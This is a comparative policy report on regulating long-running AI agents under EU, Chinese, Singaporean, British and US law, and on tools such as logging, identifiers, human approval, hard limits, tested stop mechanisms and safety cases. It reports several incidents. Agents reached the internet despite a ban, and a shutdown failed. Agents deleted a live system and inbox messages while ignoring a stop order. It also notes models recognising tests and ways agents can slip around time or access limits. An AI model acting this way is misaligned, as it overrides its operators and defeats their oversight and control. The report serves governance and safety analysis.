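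The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 would close part of this gap. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the contract and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

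Even a strict reading of purpose leaves some of the most worrying agents outside the high-risk category. Annex III mostly covers decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities. The ability to break into a hospital's computers, copy itself or run a three-week fraud does not make an agent high-risk, since no provider sells it for those purposes.

The Act's route to stricter duties for products also depends on consequences. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that software has a safety function only if its provider intends one, and excludes tools that merely automate tasks or add convenience. But Article 6 now also treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act has no equivalent rule for agents whose failure would cause financial loss, such as by emptying a bank account.

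### Extending the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act. Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, how easily people can reverse the outcome, and what harm the system has already done. These criteria would suit a long-running agent well.

The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. It could add an agent that negotiates employees' working hours, because employment is already on the list. Adding "agents that spend money unattended for more than a day" would take new legislation, however good the Commission's evidence, because no area covers them. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the Act needs new areas.

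Timing is a further obstacle. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this the most consequential change. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is fair, since companies can hardly comply with standards that have not been written. Article 7 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the Commission may not be able to extend the Annex III list before December 2027.

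Systems on the market by those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Many agents get a new underlying model every few months, so their exemption will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### When somebody changes the system

Article 25 covers only some of the changes made to a system after release. A company takes over the provider's legal duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, or if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk.

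A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. A system that is not high-risk has no such assessment, so the furniture shop in the earlier example could give its customer-service agent a browser, an email account and three-week tasks without making a substantial modification, even though these changes were the reason to move the agent to a stricter tier. If the shop used the same agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the agent had no new tools.

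The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help whoever takes over its role by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion that keeps a provider out of the high-risk tier can therefore also leave its customers without this help.

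An agent's behaviour sometimes changes without anyone modifying it, which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call behavioural drift in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. For example, an agent that saves notes on every conversation may handle refunds differently after six months. It isn't clear when such drift becomes a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, companies that want to sell such agents will have to keep much better records or limit what the agents remember.

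### The web agent under both routes

Suppose the start-up sells its web agent for shopping, travel and filling in forms, and excludes every high-risk use throughout its materials. The agent must tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but few other duties apply. The table shows the effects of various changes, assuming that the high-risk rules apply and the draft guidelines become final.

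| Change | Model route | System route |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up gives the agent a bank account and doubles its longest run to eight days | Could support a designation, whose duties would fall on the model's developer | No change |
| The start-up advertises it for "any office job" | No change | Probably high-risk |
| A recruitment agency uses it to rank applicants | No change | High-risk, with the agency as provider |
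| The developer trains the model further, to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Presumption applies, and the developer must notify | No change |
| A fraudster uses it to deceive pensioners | Evidence of impact at most | No change |

The change in the first row probably adds the most danger, but it creates no new duty for the company that makes the change. The agency in the third row, by contrast, takes on duties designed for a manufacturer, even though it may have only three staff and it didn't build the system and can't inspect it.

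A national authority has little room to act against an AI system just because it is dangerous. Under Article 79 it can evaluate a risky system and order corrections, a withdrawal or a recall if the system breaks the Act's rules, but few of those rules apply to an agent outside the high-risk tier. Article 82 covers systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act, but only those in the high-risk tier. Consumer and product safety law still applies and might fill some of the gap.

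### Do the existing categories fit agents?

The European Commission holds that the AI Act covers AI agents. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, and the Act has rules for both. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, takes the same position in Bertuzzi (2026), *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*. Nannini and colleagues see an advantage in having no separate category for agents, because lawmakers don't have to rewrite a definition whenever designs change. This is a good point, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't agree on what an agent is.

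Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but argue that its duties fit them badly. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but an agent allocating housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct answer. Privacy rules are written for companies that gather data for a defined purpose, while an agent keeps collecting data as it moves between tasks. The Act also does little about unequal access to agents or biased decisions that build up over long tasks.

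Gardhouse and Oueslati's objection about human oversight is the most relevant to long-running agents. Article 14 requires a means of stopping a high-risk system, on the assumption that stopping it makes it safe. They mention an Amazon programming agent that deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. A stop button would have been no use once the deletion was complete. Gardhouse and Oueslati would put more weight on automatic logging and on detecting unusual behaviour.

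They also object that only model developers have to address criminal misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. The web agent's model is below the threshold and the system is not high-risk, so neither the model's developer nor the agent's provider has a specific duty under the Act to prevent misuse. Much of the critique concerns agents that fall into both strict tiers. Better standards and guidance could fix many of those problems, but they would not help with an agent that falls into neither tier.

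The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. It has invited bids for work on testing their safety and security, and in the *Call for participants* its AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. The Commission could do more without new legislation. Designating one model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of its autonomy would show developers what evidence the Commission considers sufficient. Final guidelines as firm as the May draft would make it harder to sell a general agent under a narrow description. But the Parliament and the member states would have to change the Act to impose stricter duties on the start-up itself because its agent now runs for eight days with a bank account.

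## Rules for agents in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, the start-up that sells the $20 web agent takes on no new duty when it gives the agent a bank account and eight-day tasks. Some other governments have written policies specifically for agents. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) carries the abstract of a working paper in which the law professor Larry Catá Backer compares thirteen laws, orders and frameworks that bear on agents. Backer finds that they share words such as autonomy, oversight and accountability, but that these words have different practical effects in each country. The texts therefore need comparing on what puts an agent under stricter duties, who decides, what the duties are, and whether they are binding.

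### China: tiers by sector and impact

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued its Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents jointly with the national planning commission and the industry ministry. The opinions define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. An ordinary chatbot would fall outside this definition because it does not execute tasks. In Sinocism's translation, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the regulator says it acted because agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

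Under China's policy, officials are to sort agents by "application scenarios and potential impacts", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Autonomy is the reason for the policy, but it doesn't determine an agent's tier. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit. They can then require providers to file details of an agent, have it tested and recall it. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' own assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

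The web agent would probably start in the lower tier, since its customers use it for errands and paperwork. If a hospital began using it to schedule operations, it would probably move to the upper tier, even with the same model and tools. It is unclear whether doubling the length of its longest run would change its tier. Giving it access to a bank account might, because that would increase its potential impact, but the Opinions contain no method for measuring impact and no procedure for moving an agent between tiers.

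The Opinions don't list the sensitive sectors either. The best available clue is their call for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. They also name 19 uses for agents that the government wants to promote, including power dispatching, credit approval and court work, but this is not a list of high-risk uses. Geopolitechs expects finance, medicine, government approvals and the courts to face the strictest requirements. That forecast is reasonable, but the Opinions don't commit officials to it.

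### Which decisions an agent may take

The most original part of the Chinese policy divides decisions into those that only the user may take, those an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions, and the agent must not exceed what they authorised.

For example, the agent that bought brass buckles might be allowed to search the web by itself but need authorisation to place the order, while only the owner could raise the $3,000 limit. This division is a guess, because the Opinions leave officials to define the boundaries. The length of an authorisation also matters. An owner who clicks "yes" once to "buy supplies up to $3,000 a month" has authorised purchases for as long as the agent keeps running. A right to the final say does little to protect owners who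 learn of a payment after the money has gone.

Rules about permission work only if technical limits enforce them. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think Western fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can in practice impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and shutdown mechanisms. A prepaid card, for example, prevents an agent from spending more than the balance. But in laboratory incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet even though the company had forbidden it, and in September its automatic shutdown failed. The Chinese experts are right that hard limits can contain an agent, but somebody has to check that those limits work.

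### The claim that China's rules became binding on 15 July

Nair, in *China activates world’s first national AI agent governance framework*, describes the Opinions as a binding regulation that took effect on 15 July 2026. This appears to be a mistake. The full translation contains no effective date, penalties or deadline for companies to comply, and the state news agency Xinhua calls the document guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

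The 15 July date belongs to a separate set of rules, the Interim Measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reported in April that these rules would start on that date, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same date. Nair's article discusses both documents together, which may be why the date was applied to both. The Interim Measures would not cover an agent that only books restaurants, though they could cover a companion app that also does so.

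The two documents also differ in legal form. Chinese ministries generally use "measures" for rules that companies must follow and "opinions" to set policy for officials. A Chinese provider would still be unwise to ignore the Opinions, because officials can pursue the same aims through binding laws, and providers of public generative AI services already have to file their models. The Chinese text that Sinocism prints beside its translation refers to compulsory standards (强制性标准) in the four sectors, which companies would have to obey once the government issued them. Organisations that deploy or use agents already have more detailed advice in guidelines of 1 July, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*.

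### Singapore: a good list of risks and no obligation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and a revised version, 1.5, by the middle of the year. Backer classifies the framework as voluntary. The company that deploys an agent judges the risk, chooses the safeguards and decides whether it has done enough.

Under the framework, a company should first assess how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The severity of harm depends on the field the agent is used in, the sensitive data and outside systems it can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. The likelihood depends on how much autonomy the agent has and how complex its task is. The company should then limit the agent's tools and permissions, name the people responsible for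 it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. The framework recommends human approval at chosen points, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion, but warns against requesting it too often.

A careful manager working through Singapore's questions would have seen that the furniture shop's customer-service agent needed a new assessment after its third update, which gave it access to outside systems, more complex tasks and the ability to send messages that nobody could take back. The EU's categories did not capture this update.

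Singapore's framework mainly helps companies that already want to behave well. Nobody checks the assessment, and the framework sets no score at which a company must do more. Binding laws on matters such as personal data still apply, so a shop that leaked its customers' addresses could be penalised for the leak but not for skipping the assessment. The lack of enforcement is a reasonable trade-off for speed while the technology changes every few months, and Singapore could revise the text within half a year because it isn't a statute.

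*Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one. The contrast holds for sensitive sectors, where Chinese officials decide which uses to allow. For office work and entertainment, the two approaches are more alike, because China also leaves most of the assessment to companies.

### Britain: the same duties with or without an agent

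Britain has no general AI law. Its four main digital regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA (competition and consumer protection), the FCA (finance), the Information Commission (personal data) and Ofcom (communications). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, the DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. A firm owes its customers the same duties whether an employee or an agent deals with them, however autonomous the agent is.

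The CMA (2026) applied this to Meta's personal agent, Muse, on 24 November, the day it launched in Britain. Meta must describe the agent clearly, disclose key information and offer fair terms. These duties are legally binding, and since 2025 the CMA has been able to fine a company that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The same duties apply to ordinary household products, and they do not become stricter because a product can run for eight days.

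Some British rules become stricter when an agent takes on a particular activity. If the start-up lets its web agent start payments directly from customers' bank accounts, the agent's provider might be offering a payment initiation service. This needs the FCA's authorisation or registration, and running one without it can be a crime. (EU payment law has a similar rule, separate from the AI Act.) The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so a software company can't assume that financial regulation doesn't apply to it.

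Data protection law imposes extra duties when an organisation takes a significant decision about someone with no meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention if they ask for it. These duties would apply if an agent rejected loan applications on its own. They wouldn't apply if a clerk seriously considered each of the agent's recommendations, but approving them all unread probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. The rule is a small example of requirements becoming stricter when an agent acts without human involvement, though it protects only the person the decision is about and not, for example, a company whose servers the agent breaks into.

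Britain's National Cyber Security Centre varies its advice with an agent's general level of autonomy. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises the centre's interim guidance from August, which distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves, agents that a person supervises and agents that act alone. The guidance recommends stronger controls the more freely an agent acts. It also advises companies not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. The controls include isolation, a separate identity for each agent and a way to switch it off. The advice is sensible, but companies may ignore it.

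The regulators can apply these laws well only if they know which agents firms plan to release. They set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market in a letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore also notes that no senior minister has said how public services should deal with agents acting for citizens. Consumer law is a poor remedy for a claimant who loses a month's income because an agent filled in a benefits form wrongly.

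### A British power to inspect developers

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government has not introduced a separate frontier AI bill and is instead trying to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, the Cabinet Office promises to explore strengthening the bill against autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The government will also examine how companies could identify and report near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

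Within days, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government went further and proposed a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith objects that this gives ministers very broad discretion. This is a reasonable objection, because a company can't prepare for a power whose limits it doesn't know. But almost all the leading developers are foreign, so a power that applied only within Britain would cover few of the models that matter.

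The clause could give the UK AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, which it now does largely by agreement with their developers. Britain could then find out what an unreleased agent can do even if its developer preferred not to share that information. It would still need a rule for what happens after a test, including a threshold above which stricter duties apply.

### California and New York: the developer's size

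California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law calls these companies frontier developers. It reserves its strictest duties for large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a model above the line. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

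A company's tier can therefore change without any change in its models. Suppose a developer has already trained a model above the threshold, and its revenue rises from $480 million in 2026 to $520 million in 2027. Because the tier depends on revenue in the previous calendar year, the company would become a large frontier developer in 2028 and owe the extra duties, even if it had released nothing since 2026. A rival with $300 million in revenue would stay in the lighter tier even if its agent were far more capable.

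The 10²⁶ threshold causes a bigger problem, because SB 53's duty to publish information at release covers only models trained with more compute than that. A company whose largest model is above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but the duty does not extend to its models below it. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less compute, so the duty would not cover them. Anthropic publishes such information anyway, but the law would not require a less forthcoming company with equally efficient training to do the same.

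Autonomy does appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control, and one that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A fraudster using the web agent would cause far less harm than this.

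The Hugging Face break-in might not have been reportable either. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents met those conditions, and the lower compute threshold that Anthropic wants would not have settled the question.

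New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it now uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new office within the state's financial regulator in charge. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law omits an earlier version's ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

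California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. It could propose lowering the compute threshold or adding a measure of ability, such as a score on a public index. Only the legislature can change the definitions, so a recommendation made in January might not become law until a year or more later.

### When an American business uses the agent

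Neither state law covers a company that only builds or uses an agent on somebody else's model. Such a company is governed mainly by ordinary law. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expects that American companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do, and advises them to build in authority limits and logs from the start. This is a prediction about courts and regulators, but older law already makes companies responsible for some of what their software does. A model statute from 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, allows software to make a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. A customer whose agent orders 2,000 buckles usually can't avoid paying by saying that nobody looked at the order.

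Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*, reports that California's legislature also passed a bill specific to employment, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", at the end of August. The bill would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline workers. The San Francisco shop whose agent recommended a dismissal that month would probably have complied, because people reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. Like Britain's rule on automated decisions, the bill applies when no person is involved in the decision, however capable the system is.

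### Washington: orders, drafts and a voluntary review

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models or agents. Nair reports that, as of 6 July, the research service that advises Congress knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI. That seems to conflict with one of Backer's thirteen documents, a cybersecurity advisory on agents from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. The research service may have counted only guidance that the US government issued alone. In either case, the advisory creates no duties for companies.

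President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is also on Backer's list. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't impose new duties on private developers without support from a statute. Backer describes the American approach as "market sovereignty fused with national security", which fits the government's review of new models for dangerous abilities, a process Axios reported is voluntary. The review may well measure what an agent can do, but a developer has no general legal duty to hold a model back because of the result.

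The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that refused would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss of control, among other dangers, but the requirement would apply only to models above the compute threshold.

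Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates consider it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to go to court to block a model. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A weak federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be introduced again.

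On 4 September, state legislators from California, Illinois and New York called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, according to Mills. Developers and policymakers would negotiate the pace of development, independent bodies would verify compliance, and companies would report incidents of misalignment in a standard way. The call has no legal force, and Mills doubts that states have the authority to impose a pace. The lawmakers also haven't specified a measure of pace, which verifiers would need to check compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI already disagree about whether pretraining loss is a suitable limit.

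### Permission, use or size

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What brings stricter duties | Who decides | Main duties | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (Opinions) | Use in a sensitive sector, or high potential impact | Internet regulator with the sector's regulator | Filing, testing, recall; limits on what agents may decide | No, but officials can act through laws that bind |
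| Singapore | Access, irreversible actions, autonomy, complexity | The company itself | Limits on tools, human approval, testing, monitoring | No |
| United Kingdom | A regulated activity, or a significant decision with no human involvement | The regulator for that field | Fair dealing, authorisation, a right to human review | Yes; the cyber guidance does not bind |
| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, then more than $500 million in revenue | Thresholds in the law; attorney general enforces | Safety framework, release information, incident reports | Yes |
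| New York | The same thresholds | Thresholds in the law; new state office oversees | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | From 1 January 2027 |
| US federal government | None in force | No one | Voluntary review of new models | No |

China and Singapore come closest to regulating what makes a long-running agent dangerous, because their texts address what it may do without a person involved, but those texts aren't binding. Britain holds a firm responsible for how it uses an agent. This works when a harmed customer can find the firm and prove what happened, but less well when an agent attacks people with no connection to the firm. California and New York apply their rules according to the developer's size, so they can demand information about unreleased models, but they don't cover a start-up that gives an agent access to a bank account. None of these jurisdictions places an agent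 under stricter rules because a test shows that it has become more capable. California comes closest, since a large developer's framework must set out how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. However, the developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

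## What stricter regulation would require

When an agent meets a trigger, the regulator has to decide what the agent's provider or deployer must do. The duties range from filling in a form to taking the agent off the market. The lighter duties matter because evidence about a new agent is usually poor at first. A regulator that can only ban agents will either do so too readily or wait until the harm is obvious.

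### Registration and records

The lightest duty is registration. The provider tells the regulator who is responsible for the agent, which model and tools it uses and roughly how many customers it has, and updates the entry after a major change. This takes a few hours. Registration prevents no harm by itself, and fraudsters won't register, but the regulator learns whom to ask about the agents that are registered. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that the facts in the early index of agents had to be collected by hand, because until then nobody could say reliably which organisations were building them.

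Records go further, because they let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends logging each input, tool call and result, along with the plans the agent rejected, in a form that reveals tampering. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software, unlike human employees, can keep such logs automatically. If the agent that bought brass buckles misread a delivery time, the log would show the supplier's original figure, while the agent's own summary would repeat the mistake.

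The main drawback of logging agents' activity is the loss of privacy. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, warn that if agents do much of what people now do, information about agents becomes information about their users. They suggest matching the detail of the logs to the risk, and giving investigators identifiable records only when they show a compelling need. Logs may have to be kept after an agent is no longer in use, because some harms, such as bias in a hiring agent's decisions, become visible only over years. Customers with confidential data may prefer real-time monitoring, which can block a forbidden action without storing anything, but without logs nobody can investigate a harm that the monitor missed.

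### Identifiers

Logs help only if the victim of an agent's action can find out whose agent it was. The administrator of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used had no company to complain to. An identifier attached to an agent's messages and requests would solve this. Chan and colleagues leave three choices open: which actions carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved.

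*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out what an outsider should be able to verify. The buckle supplier, for example, could check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for the bicycle-bag company, and that the company has authorised it to place the order. These checks don't require publishing the owner's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that only authorised parties, such as those taking legal action, might see the owner's identity.

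Some methods of identifying agents already work. According to the Singapore report, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so a website can tell the real agent from an impostor. But a signature proves only where a request came from. Many agents also have an agent card, a published description of their abilities and operator. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no third party vouches for these cards, so a dishonest operator can write anything. Chan and colleagues suggest independent certifiers like those that vouch for secure websites.

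A long-running agent may still be working after the person who authorised it has logged off or left the company, so somebody has to decide when its authority expires. NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* mentions over 600 responses and a planned demonstration project. A law requiring certified identifiers now would therefore have no settled standard to refer to.

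### Human approval

Asking a person to approve costly or irreversible actions is a popular safeguard and the one researchers have tested most. It works badly when requests are frequent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers decided whether to approve an agent's commands during a programming session. A clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to justify making the automated check its default. Still, its usage data are consistent with the experiment, since users approve 97% of permission requests. But they reject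 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do seem to read some kinds of request.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of everyday errands. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the seven, or 32% if a fairly harmless phone call to the airport is excluded. Each request included a plain-language explanation of what the agent would do and what it would cost, which may be why these participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers.

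Yan also tested asking for approval less often. In one version, a model selected ten actions for approval, including all seven that overstepped, and participants allowed 46% of the oversteps. In another, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Cutting requests from 18 to ten evidently did not make people more careful. Fatigue probably matters more at the volume of requests programmers face.

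Habit can also build up over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while their comments per review fell by about a fifth. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. But reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less, which suggests that they were looking less closely.

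*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending fewer requests to a reviewer who gets tired can be safer than sending everything. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day, of which five are dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops one every four days. If a filter sends the reviewer only 20 actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches half of those four, the reviewer stops two a day. The fifth dangerous action goes ahead without review, so somebody also has to check samples of the actions the filter doesn't send to the reviewer.

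The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the user can undo the action.

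A regulator should therefore require approval for only a few kinds of action, such as a first payment to a new supplier or a permanent deletion, and should check that the approvers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers and barring anyone from approving work they benefit from. Deployers could also plant one bad request in every hundred and report how many their reviewers catch. This would cost little and show when an approval rule has stopped working.

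### Limits and a tested stop

A hard limit, such as the balance on a prepaid card, works even when nobody is watching the agent. Such limits follow a principle that security engineers call least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task. The Singapore report finds that governments and companies widely agree on this principle, but their agreement doesn't show how much harm it prevents. The report also explains that an agent's file and network access must both be restricted, because an agent can use either one to get around limits on the other.

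Limits make agents less useful and take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Limits on running time are also easy to evade if an agent can leave notes for a later run. A rule that stops an agent after eight hours should count a new run that uses the old notes as part of the same job.

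An agent can cause harm while staying within its limits, so the deployer also needs a way to stop it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her inbox and ignore her order to stop. The model can fail to follow an instruction in a chat, so the stop mechanism has to operate outside the agent, in software the agent cannot change. Someone also has to test the mechanism, as OpenAI's failed shutdown showed.

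A useful drill would start a long task, let the agent create helpers, stop it without warning and then look for anything still running. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created another agent. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for instance if it has cancelled an old order but not yet placed the new one. The Singapore report therefore recommends ways to slow, pause and redirect an agent, and to reverse its recent actions where possible.

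### Evaluation and safety cases

Independent evaluation before release addresses the risk that a provider will judge its own agent too leniently. Outside evaluators test the agent with the tools and permissions that customers will give it. At the illustrative price of $50,000 a test, a large provider can afford this, but it is a serious expense for a start-up. Testing also delays the release by weeks. A pass is still weak evidence of safety if the agent may have recognised that it was being tested.

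A safety case requires more, because the provider has to argue that the agent is safe enough for a particular use and give evidence for each step of the argument. The start-up that sells the $20 web agent might claim that no customer can lose more than $500. It would then have to show that the card has a $500 limit and that the agent cannot open other accounts or sign contracts in the customer's name. A regulator can challenge the weakest step, and everyone knows in advance which failures would undermine the argument. OpenAI's pause in September followed this logic, because the breach had contradicted an assumption in its safety argument.

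Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Safety cases don't always work, though. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers because people had treated it as paperwork. Engineers understand fuel pipes far better than language models, so a safety case for an agent will rest more on limits and monitoring than on predictions of what the model will do.

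### Licensing, suspension and withdrawal

Under a licensing system, the provider may not proceed until the regulator agrees. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, would create three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown |
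| Compute | Data centres and cloud services above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Continued compliance, with automatic approval if there is no significant gain in capability |

The regulator could order a shutdown, revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges. It would also enforce prohibitions that apply even below the compute thresholds. These cover AI that surpasses humans in general tasks, escapes its environment or improves other AI systems, and any system without a safety case showing that it won't use the capabilities of concern.

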